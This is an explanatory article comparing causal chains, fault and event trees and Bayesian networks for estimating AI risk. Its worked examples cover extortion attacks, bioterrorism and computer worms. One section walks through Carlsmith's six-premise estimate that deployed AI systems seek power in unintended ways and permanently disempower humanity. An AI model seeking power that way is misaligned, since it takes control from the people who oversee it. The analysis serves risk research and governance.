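# Choosing a model architecture for AI risk estimation: causal chains, Bayesian networks and simulations

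## What does a quantitative AI risk model have to represent?

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how much harm to expect from an AI system, usually over a year, based on facts about the system, the people who use it and the setting they use it in. Engineers in other industries have built similar models for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which analysts split a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each failure a probability and combined the probabilities. Work on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can take on many kinds of task, is much newer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, describes the field as still in its infancy.

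A numerical risk estimate is useful mainly because people can compare it with a limit. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, and applying that rule requires an estimated failure rate. Before entering any numbers, a modeller has to decide which variables to include, how they connect, and how to compute the total. These decisions make up the model's architecture.

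### Hazard, harm and scenario

A hazard is a source of possible damage, and harm is the damage that results. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) use an ocean crossing to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth.

An AI hazard is often a capability, such as the ability to write working malware. The harm might be the money a small firm loses when criminals lock its files and demand payment. A scenario is one specified path from the hazard to the harm, with its actors, targets and steps. Murray and colleagues take their worked examples from cyber attacks. To choose scenarios, they combine lists of actors, targets and types of attack. The lists they cite would yield 560 combinations, which they narrow to a small set by asking which are plausible, which have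 happened before, and where AI would help the attacker most. A companion paper works through nine scenarios.

A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems, measures only the hazard end of this path. Cybench, for instance, consists of hacking exercises from security competitions. A high score is good evidence that a system can solve such exercises, but it doesn't show how many criminals would use the system, which firms they would pick, whether those firms keep backups, or what a successful attack costs. Most AI companies' safety frameworks nevertheless set their thresholds in terms of capabilities, as Murray and colleagues point out. A capability that looks tolerable by itself can also become worrying when combined with another, which separate scores will not reveal.

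### The definition of risk

Kaplan and Garrick, two American risk analysts, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …}

They object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, and prefer "probability and consequence". Multiplying makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion equal to a certain loss of $1 million, though few people would treat the two alike. They instead want a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much.

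A list of scenarios is always incomplete, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study stressed. Kaplan and Garrick reply that analysts should add an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimate its probability as they would for any listed scenario. The absence of any such scenario so far is evidence that this probability is low. This evidence is strong for a technology with a long, stable operating record but much weaker for AI systems, which change every few months. Jackson and colleagues also note that AI developers cannot specify and bound their failure modes as the nuclear and aerospace industries can.

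Despite the 1981 warning, the working formula in AI risk modelling is a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from small firms in some region, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $1 million a year. This figure is an average, so it doesn't show how much damage a bad year could bring. To recover some of this information, Murray and colleagues give each term a range instead of a single value and recompute the total many times with values drawn from the ranges (Monte Carlo sampling). They can then estimate the probability that annual damage exceeds a given amount.

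For deliberate misuse, they also split the frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each actor makes. This is useful because AI can affect the two separately. It may lead people into crime who previously lacked the skill, and it may let existing criminals work faster.

### Baseline and uplift

The $1 million above is the baseline, or the risk without AI assistance. To measure AI's effect, a model must also estimate the risk with AI assistance. The difference between the two is the uplift. If AI tools raised the attempts in the example to 1,500 a year and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm would be $2.25 million and the uplift $1.25 million. Each increase is modest alone, but together they more than double the expected harm because the number of attempts is multiplied by the success rate.

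The baseline is usually the easier of the two to estimate, since historical rates and case reports are available, but it is getting harder. Because AI already raises the risk of cyber attacks, recent incident records no longer describe a world without AI. Murray and colleagues chose cyber attacks for their first models partly because of this increased risk. They note that the idea of a baseline does not carry over in the same way to loss of control, where the AI system itself escapes human direction, because without the AI there is no scenario.

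### Conditional probability and dependence

The middle term of the formula, the probability of success, usually covers several steps. An extortionist has to get into a firm's network and then lock its files. The probability of both events is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given that the first has happened*:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The term P(B | A) is a conditional probability, here the chance that an attacker completes the second step given that they have completed the first. Say that 10% of attempts get into a network, and that 20% of those go on to lock the files. The product is 2%, as in the example. Suppose also that only 5% of all attempts, including those that never got in, come from people who could have locked the files if given access. A modeller who used that 5% instead of the 20% would get 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and would understate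 the harm by a factor of four. The two figures differ because the steps are dependent, so attackers who get in are more likely than attackers in general to be able to lock the files. When the steps are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B).

The main terms of the formula can also depend on each other. More criminals would presumably try an attack if it were more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues say that their models leave out this link, and that they did not connect every variable to every other because of the computation required.

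### Ignorance and chance

In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate, one year might bring 12 successes and the next 28, even if everyone knew the rate exactly. Specialists call this uncertainty from chance aleatory. In practice nobody knows the rate exactly, and it might be 1% or 5%. This uncertainty from ignorance is called epistemic. More data will reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

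People have long confused frequency with probability. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, sorted the rival vocabularies into a table he labelled "Linguistic Chaos". His remedy, already present in Kaplan and Garrick (1981), is to use a separate word for each idea. *Frequency* is the outcome of repeated trials, at least in a thought experiment, and *probability* is a degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick define the scale of probability with a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. An expert can therefore assign a probability to an event that has never happened, or to a frequency, for example 90% confidence that fewer than 4% of attempts succeed.

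A model's answer depends partly on whether it represents both ignorance and variation. Murray and colleagues collect ranges from experts that reflect ignorance about average values but not variation between attacks. They acknowledge that this omission probably understates the total where damage is "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the harm, and they advise modelling such events separately.

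### Where the numbers come from

Experiments supply some of the model's inputs, which modellers call parameters. These experiments include benchmarks, red-teaming exercises, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour from a system, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Red-teaming and uplift studies are more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive and apply to one AI model at a time, so they go out of date quickly. Incident records are the most direct evidence about harm, but in 2025 too few reports involved AI for statistical use. Murray and colleagues therefore rely mainly on benchmarks and use expert judgement to convert the scores into parameters.

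Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgements as numbers. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's answers in between. Each expert first estimates alone. The panel then discusses the estimates, everyone may revise, and the organisers combine the final estimates. For every parameter, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to curb overconfidence.

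The questions link capability to risk. For example, if a certain task is the hardest that an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that system to develop a given type of malware? The panel answers this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, and the modeller draws a line through the answers. Anyone can then use the line to read off a parameter for a new AI system from its benchmark result. But this takes up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, from people who know both AI and the risk domain.

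In one check on their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but it involved a single reviewer and cannot show that the other nine figures were right. They also tried language models as stand-in experts, prompting one with five invented professional profiles and averaging the answers. The trend in its estimates closely followed that of one of two human panels, which means the two panels differed from each other.

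### Who asks for such models

The most specific official demand comes from the European Union, whose AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code appeared on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

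The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available as an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to writing scenarios for each systemic risk, using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, but the chapter doesn't name a method that qualifies. It also doesn't require numbers, so a provider may express an estimate as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate".

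Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, observe that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to settle competing claims about which methods are state of the art. They propose asking whether a method is feasible now, whether its benefit justifies its burden, and whether outsiders can scrutinise it. Other instruments are even vaguer. Jackson and colleagues find the same gap in California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, and in companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI safety.

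The vagueness has begun to matter in practice. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it can now request documents, run its own evaluations and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how recent safety incidents had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The code was still in its 2025 form in September 2026. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

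### Three families of architecture

Until someone defines the state of the art, modellers have to choose a structure themselves from three broad families. A causal chain multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, as in the extortion example. Its branching forms are the event tree, which works forward from a starting event to its possible outcomes, and the fault tree, which works backward from a harm to its possible causes.

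A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which each node is a variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first, so a single factor, such as an attacker's skill, can affect several steps.

A simulation model applies rules for how a system changes over time, for instance how attackers and defenders respond to each other month by month, and the modeller estimates the harm from the result. Models often combine approaches. Murray and colleagues, for example, place fragments of event and fault trees inside a Bayesian network.

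## What does a causal chain capture, and when does multiplying its steps mislead?

A causal chain is the simplest of the three families. To see how it behaves, take a fuller version of the extortion example, again with invented figures. Criminals make 240 attempts a year to extort money from small firms in a region. To succeed, an attacker has to get into a firm's network, disable its backups and lock its files. Each of these steps succeeds in 30% of attempts, and each successful attack costs the victim $200,000. If the steps are independent, the calculation runs as follows:

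- Probability of success: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%
- Successes per year: 240 × 0.027 = 6.48, or about 6.5
- Expected harm per year: 6.48 × $200,000 = about $1.3 million

Because every step is necessary, changing any one of them changes the total in proportion. If firms moved their backups out of reach and cut that step to 15%, the expected harm would halve to about $650,000. Halving either of the other steps would do the same.

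### Event trees and fault trees

In an event tree for a nuclear reactor, the starting event, or trigger, might be a loss of coolant, and each branching point is a safety system or an operator's action that either works or fails. In the extortion example the trigger is an attempt, and the 240 attempts end in four ways:

| Where the attempt ends | Attempts per year |
|---|---|
| The attacker never gets into the network | 168 |
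| The attacker gets in but cannot disable the backups | 50.4 |
| The attacker disables the backups but cannot lock the files | 15.1 |
| The attacker locks the files | 6.5 |

A plain chain keeps only the bottom row, while the tree lets a modeller attach harm to the other endings too. If cleaning up after a break-in costs a firm $10,000 even when the attacker gets no further, the 65.5 partial attacks would add about $655,000 a year, raising the original total by about half. For simplicity, the calculations from here on leave out that cost.

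In a fault tree, the analyst joins the causes of the harm with logical gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and its rule for independent causes is the familiar multiplication. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Its rule is to multiply the chances that each cause *fails* to occur, then subtract the result from 1:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose an attacker can get into a firm's network in two ways. A fake email tricks an employee into giving up a password in 20% of attempts, and out-of-date software lets the attacker in 12.5% of the time. The probability that at least one of these works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.30, which could be the source of the 30% for that step. Adding the two probabilities would give 32.5%, because it double-counts the attempts in which both work. The tree also shows that a firm gains less than it might expect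 from closing one way in. Perfectly updated software would cut the probability of this step from 30% to 20%, and the expected harm from $1.3 million to about $860,000.

A fault tree can supply the probability at a branching point of an event tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study combined the two this way. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of both trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

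The study was controversial, and in 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on it to the commission. The group wanted regulators to use event and fault trees more widely. But it concluded that the study, which relied on thin data, had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities, and it could not say whether those probabilities were too high or too low. It also criticised the study's executive summary, and the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

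### Conditioning each step on the ones before it

The 2.7% in the extortion example depends on the assumption of independence. For dependent steps, the conditional probability rule extends from two steps to three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose that 50% of the attackers who get in can disable the backups, and that 60% of those can also lock the files. The chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9%, which gives 21.6 successes and $4.3 million a year. That is more than three times the first estimate, even though each step could still have a 30% success rate among attackers in general.

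Later steps often become more likely in this way because a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, helps with all of them. Someone using a chain has to adjust the later probabilities to account for this. Dependence can also lower the expected harm. If a break-in usually sets off an alarm, the probability of each later step might fall to 20%, and the expected harm would be about $580,000.

We can therefore learn little about the total harm from knowing only that each step succeeds 30% of the time. If the same attackers succeed at every step, all 72 who get in will lock the files, and the harm is $14.4 million. If no attacker can manage all three steps, the harm is zero.

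When causes tend to occur together, assuming independence makes the estimate too low for an AND gate and too high for an OR gate. For example, if the firms that fall for fake emails are the same ones that neglect their software, the two ways in overlap, and the chance of getting in may be as low as 20% instead of 30%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In the extortion example, a modeller could in principle count real attacks and measure the conditional probabilities. For events without precedent, the modeller has to estimate them by judgement. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a well-known attempt. It estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy its long-term potential, which Carlsmith calls an existential catastrophe.

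The argument has six premises. The systems in question can outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would do for those plans. Carlsmith conditions each premise on all the earlier ones:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
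| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
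| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. His explanations show what it means to condition on earlier premises. He considers the fourth premise much more likely once the second and third are true, because people would then probably be building dangerous systems that some of them are tempted to use. He gives the fifth premise 40%. The $1 trillion in damage it starts from is only about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, which is far from the defeat of humanity, but he expects the danger to be serious in a world where AI systems seeking power have already caused that much damage.

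The list lets readers see where they disagree with Carlsmith. Someone who accepts all his figures except the third, and would raise that one from 40% to 80%, gets about 10%. However, the total is very unstable. Carlsmith got about 1% when he used low estimates for every premise and about 40% when he used high ones. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

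In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he revised. He also acknowledged that most of the people he talks to about the subject worry about it, a source of bias that no arrangement of premises will remove.

### The multiple-stage objection

Some critics think that arguments of this form produce numbers that are too low. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticizes an estimate by the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%.

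Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that a forecaster estimating Trump's chance of passing a later stage must assume he has passed all the earlier ones, which would tell the forecaster something about how strong a candidate he was. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the idea. Silver's 50% estimate for each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%.

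Correcting this error would still give a low probability if the first four stages really were even bets. If the last two together deserved 75%, the total would be 0.5⁴ × 0.75 = 4.7%, three times what six even bets give. The reference article accepts that a low advance probability might have been right, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. A single surprising outcome also cannot show that a 2% forecast was bad.

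Carlsmith anticipated the objection and divided it into three possible biases. People may fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so that each extra premise drags the total down. And the conclusion may come true even if some premises are false. The effect of the number of premises can be large. An argument with ten premises, each at 90%, has a total of only 35%, and a cautious person might well write 90% for something that deserves 99%. (With 99% throughout, the total is 90%.)

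To test whether the number of premises biased his estimate, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is about 4.6%, slightly lower than with six premises, whereas the bias should have made it higher. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, and says he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six, so their agreement is weak evidence against the bias. A better test would be to give the long and short versions to different people.

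The main reply to the objection is that the multiplication rule is always correct and only the numbers can be wrong, so the objection is a reason to check each conditional probability, not to avoid chains. Carlsmith also points out that an argument with very few premises can hide steps that still have to happen, and that a flaw in one method of estimating doesn't show that another method is better. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), on Tim van Gelder's blog, discusses an alleged tendency to make the opposite mistake and not multiply the probabilities of a chain of independent events at all. If a burglar has a nine in ten chance of opening each of ten locks, someone making this mistake would think the burglar very likely to get through, when the true chance is about one in three.

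These replies don't show that any particular estimate avoids the mistake. Silver's case suggests that even a skilled forecaster can write down a number as a conditional probability without having imagined the condition. The sensible precaution is to ask, at each step, what someone would believe if all the earlier steps had happened. How many steps to use is partly a separate question, about how finely to divide a scenario.

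### Several routes to the same harm

A chain gives the probability of one path. If the harm can happen in other ways, the result is a lower bound, as Carlsmith says of his own 5% estimate. People might build the systems he describes without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, or less capable systems might seek power. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases, and admits that the adjustment is unprincipled.

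His three-premise version leaves out the premise about incentives, so it allows a rough check on one of these routes. In it he gives the alignment premise 35%, compared with 40% in the longer argument, which counts only worlds with strong incentives. The two figures are consistent only if he would give the premise about 15% in the other worlds. Carrying those worlds through the rest of the short version adds about 0.4 percentage points to the estimated risk (0.65 × 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.2). By his own numbers, this omission is minor, though others may not be.

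The usual remedy is to combine all the routes with an OR gate, but a long list of alternatives can make an event look more likely than it is. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, ten independent routes at 5% each give a total of about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, and the modeller wrote 5% because it seemed suitably small, the total should have been about 10%.

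A richer structure doesn't always give a higher estimate. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Carlsmith's method because a chain implies a single causal path. It replaces the chain with a Bayesian network and estimates a 1.68% risk by 2070, about a third of Carlsmith's first estimate. The essay also uses different inputs, so the gap can't be attributed to structure alone.

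One of the essay's teaching examples starts with a 30% chance that building a human-level AI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so, which gives 24%. The essay then adds incentives, with a 60% chance that they exist. If building is feasible, the chance that someone does it is 90% with incentives and 5% without. The total drops to about 17%, and the essay attributes the drop to having left incentives out. But the drop comes from inconsistent estimates, since the weighted average of 90% and 5% is 56%, not 80%. If the 80% had properly accounted for incentives, adding them as a separate variable would have left the answer at 24%. Unpacking the step is still useful here because it shows that the 80% doesn't match the more detailed estimates.

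### Two estimates from GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has published two estimates of deliberate attacks that are chains at heart. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers an individual or very small group that causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model multiplies six terms:

- the number of people with the relevant education and money
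- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti first estimates the risk without further AI progress. He then supposes that a trial finds that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The ranges around these figures are wide, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher probability. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters",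 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the work and gave similar estimates, with the median probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

One way he handles dependence is to fill in the chain separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else who might be able to try, because skill and intent vary between these groups. In his AI scenario, the number of capable people grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people lack doctorates, and he assumes that such people are much less likely to try.

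He also adjusts the terms by hand. Since people who expect to succeed may be more willing to attempt an attack, he doubles the rate of attempts among graduates. He leaves their chance of overcoming the practical obstacles unchanged. AI should help with these obstacles, but it would also let people reach this stage who are less able than those who get there without it, and he assumes that the two effects roughly cancel. These guesses are reasonable, but a less careful modeller could use the six-term formula without thinking to make them.

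Righetti's published figures don't quite agree when multiplied. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths, but the published figure is 2,000. The likely reason is that the 2,000 is a median from 100,000 simulated runs, while the 2.5 million is an average that a few enormous epidemics pull upward. "Expected" normally refers to the average, which the median understates when damage is so unequal.

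Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malware that spreads by itself and destroys or locks data. They estimate that two such attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. Their research suggests that the main obstacle for attackers is getting an "elite exploit", their term for code that remotely takes control of widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

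The model divides attackers into five classes, from low-skilled individuals to states. For each class, it multiplies the probability that the class is capable of such an attack by the probability that at least one member would be willing. It then uses an OR gate to combine the five results into the chance that at least one class attacks during the year, and multiplies that chance by the damage to get the expected harm. If each class had a 10% chance of attacking, the OR gate would give 41%. As with the two ways into a firm's network, that figure would be too high if the classes tended to become dangerous together.

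The authors estimate harm from the first major attack only, because that attack might inspire imitators or lead defenders to improve their security, and such effects over time are difficult to represent in a chain. The willingness term depends on how many attackers a class contains, but they now think the number of attackers should have been a separate parameter.

In their AI scenario, they assume that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits within three months. The model then gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year of additional expected damage. Their survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to anyone. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, dates the authors now consider conservative.

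The survey also bears on the multiple-stage objection, because it asked for overall estimates as well as the individual terms. The median expert thought the AI scenario would raise the chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 by a factor of 3.5, to 41%. The median superforecaster thought it would triple the chance, to 15%. Combined with an assumed range of damage, the two groups' median estimates without AI progress imply expected harm of $2.4 billion and $1 billion a year, respectively, close to the historical average of about $1 billion.

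But when the survey asked for total damage from all such attacks in a year, again without AI progress, the medians were about $15 billion and $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti find these figures implausible, because the largest attacks should account for most of the harm. Between 17 and 21 people answered each wave, so the results are only suggestive. Still, the direct answers differed by a factor of six to ten depending on the question, which gives little support to the idea that people estimate better when they skip the steps.

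### Measuring cost instead of probability

Another variant keeps the sequence of steps but estimates the resources each step requires instead of its probability. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used this variant to study AI-assisted cyber attacks. Rodriguez's team chose typical attacks using both the Cyber Kill Chain, a standard list of attack stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and a collection of more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. Experts then estimated the resources for each step. The team counted any step that took at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck and measured how much AI reduces the resources the bottlenecks require.

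Costs add up along a chain, whereas probabilities multiply, so halving the cost of an expensive step reduces the total more than halving the cost of a cheap one. Suppose an extortion attempt costs the criminals $1,000: $600 to get into the network, $350 to disable the backups and $50 to lock the files. An AI tool that halves the cost of getting in saves 30% of the total. A tool that locks the files for free saves only 5%, so that step would not count as a bottleneck.

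Estimating how much harm a saving adds requires another assumption, about what the criminals do with the money. If they spend it all on further attempts, the same $240,000 budget pays for about 343 attempts instead of 240. At the original 2.7% success rate, the expected harm rises from $1.3 million to about $1.85 million. If they keep the savings, the expected harm stays at $1.3 million.

Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate likelihoods, arguing that these can identify bottlenecks just as well and may apply to more kinds of risk. This seems right for attackers who don't work for profit. A modeller can learn a good deal about an extortion gang from the price of an attempt, but much less about a state or a terrorist who would pay almost anything to succeed.

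## What does a Bayesian network add to a chain, and at what cost?

When the steps of an attack depend on each other, someone using a chain has to adjust the later probabilities to account for this. A Bayesian network instead includes the reason for the dependence as a variable.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

AI tools are a plausible reason in the extortion example. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. The agent searched for ways in, broke into networks, wrote malware and drafted ransom demands of up to $500,000. The same tool helped at every stage, which makes it a common cause.

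Suppose half of the 240 attempts a year use a strong tool, which gives each step a 50% chance of success, and the other half use a weak tool, which gives each step a 10% chance. Across all attempts, each step still succeeds 30% of the time.

The network's four nodes are the tool, getting into the firm, disabling the backups and locking the files. An arrow runs from the tool to each of the three steps, so the tool is their "parent". Every node has a probability table. The tool has no parents, so its table needs only the probabilities of its own states, 50% strong and 50% weak. A node with parents needs a probability for each combination of its parents' states. For simplicity, each step's node records whether the attacker could complete that step if they reached it, so it has a value even when the attack fails earlier.

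The tables combine by a rule called the factorisation formula. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis on modelling AI risk, gives its general form, which is equivalent to:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

With T for the tool and A, B and C for the three steps, this becomes:

P(T, A, B, C) = P(T) × P(A | T) × P(B | T) × P(C | T)

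The missing arrows are assumptions too. No arrow joins one step to another, so the formula treats the steps as independent for any given tool. If a break-in usually set off an alarm that made the later steps harder, the modeller would need arrows from the first step to the other two, and larger probability tables for those two.

| | Strong tool | Weak tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 120 | 120 |
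| Chance that each step succeeds | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that all three succeed | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Successes per year | 15 | 0.12 |

The total is 15.1 successes a year, or 6.3% of attempts, and the expected harm is $3.0 million. Assuming independence gave a success rate of 2.7% and an expected harm of $1.3 million. The expected harm more than doubles although the average for each step is unchanged, and nearly all of it comes from users of the strong tool.

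### A careful chain gives the same total

A modeller could get the same answer from a chain by using the right conditional probabilities:

0.30 × 0.433 × 0.485 = 0.063

The second figure is higher than the first because 83% of the attackers who get in have the strong tool, so their average chance of disabling the backups is 0.83 × 50% + 0.17 × 10%, or 43.3%. Of those who also disable the backups, 96% have the strong tool, which gives 48.5% for the last step. The chain needs three numbers, while the network needs one for the tool and two for each step, seven in all, so the network takes more work if only the total is needed.

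The difficulty is finding someone who can supply 0.433 and 0.485. To estimate the last figure directly, an expert has to picture the mixture of attackers who remain after two steps, and people may well do this badly, as the dispute over Nate Silver's Trump forecast suggests. The network instead needs an estimate of how often someone with this tool can lock a firm's files, which is easier to judge and could even be measured in an experiment.

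The network is also easier to revise. If the strong tool spreads from 50% to 80% of attempts, the modeller changes one number, and the result rises to 24 successes and $4.8 million a year. In the chain, the modeller has to derive all three numbers again, and they become 0.42, 0.481 and 0.496.

A common cause can affect the size of the loss as well as the steps. Suppose the strong tool also helps criminals find richer victims, so that a success costs $300,000 with the strong tool and $100,000 with the weak one. The average over all attempts is still $200,000. But almost every success involves the strong tool, so the expected harm is $4.5 million, while multiplying the averages would still give $3.0 million.

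Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method many companies already know, splits cyber risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be, much like the three-term formula for AI risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues observe that some models in this style treat the factors as independent or only weakly correlated. FAIR-BN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, combines FAIR with a Bayesian network, so a modeller can represent dependencies between the factors.

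Where the common cause sits in the network also affects how bad a bad year could be. In the example, each attempt has its own tool. If all the criminals instead share one tool, and nobody knows whether this year's version is strong or weak, the expected number of successes is still 15.1, but the actual number will be around 30 or close to zero. The chance of 25 or more successes in a year rises from about 1% to more than 40%. A chain that reports only the average would give the same result in both cases.

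### Updating on evidence

Once the tables are complete, a modeller can enter an observation at any node and recompute the others, working from effects back to causes as well as forward. Suppose that investigators confirm one completed attack and want to know which tool the gang used:

P(strong | success) = (0.5 × 0.125) / 0.063 = 0.992

One success raises the probability of the strong tool from 50% to 99%. If the gang keeps the same tool, its next attempt has a 12.4% chance of success, about twice the 6.3% for an unknown gang. A failed attempt lowers the probability of the strong tool only from 50% to 47%, because most attempts fail with either tool. A plain chain has no variable for the tool, so a modeller cannot include these updates.

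Evidence can also change the tables themselves. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving an expert's estimate the weight of an imaginary set of observations. For instance, an expert may think the strong tool gets into a firm 50% of the time, and the modeller may count this as five successes in ten attempts. If incident reports then show 14 successes in 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 19 out of 30, or 63%. The choice of ten is a judgement about the expert. With a weight of 100, the same reports would move the estimate only to 53%.

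A Bayesian network becomes as outdated as a chain if nobody maintains it. Updating depends on someone regularly supplying evidence, which Jackson and colleagues treat as a core assumption of their approach. They add that modellers must review the arrows as well as the numbers.

### Observing a variable and changing it

A policymaker usually wants to know what a change would do, and the answer can differ from what the records show. A standard example in Meyer's thesis is a garden where it rains on 20% of days and the sprinkler runs on 1% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the chance of rain is 0.6%, but turning the sprinkler on reveals nothing about the weather, so the chance of rain is still 20%.

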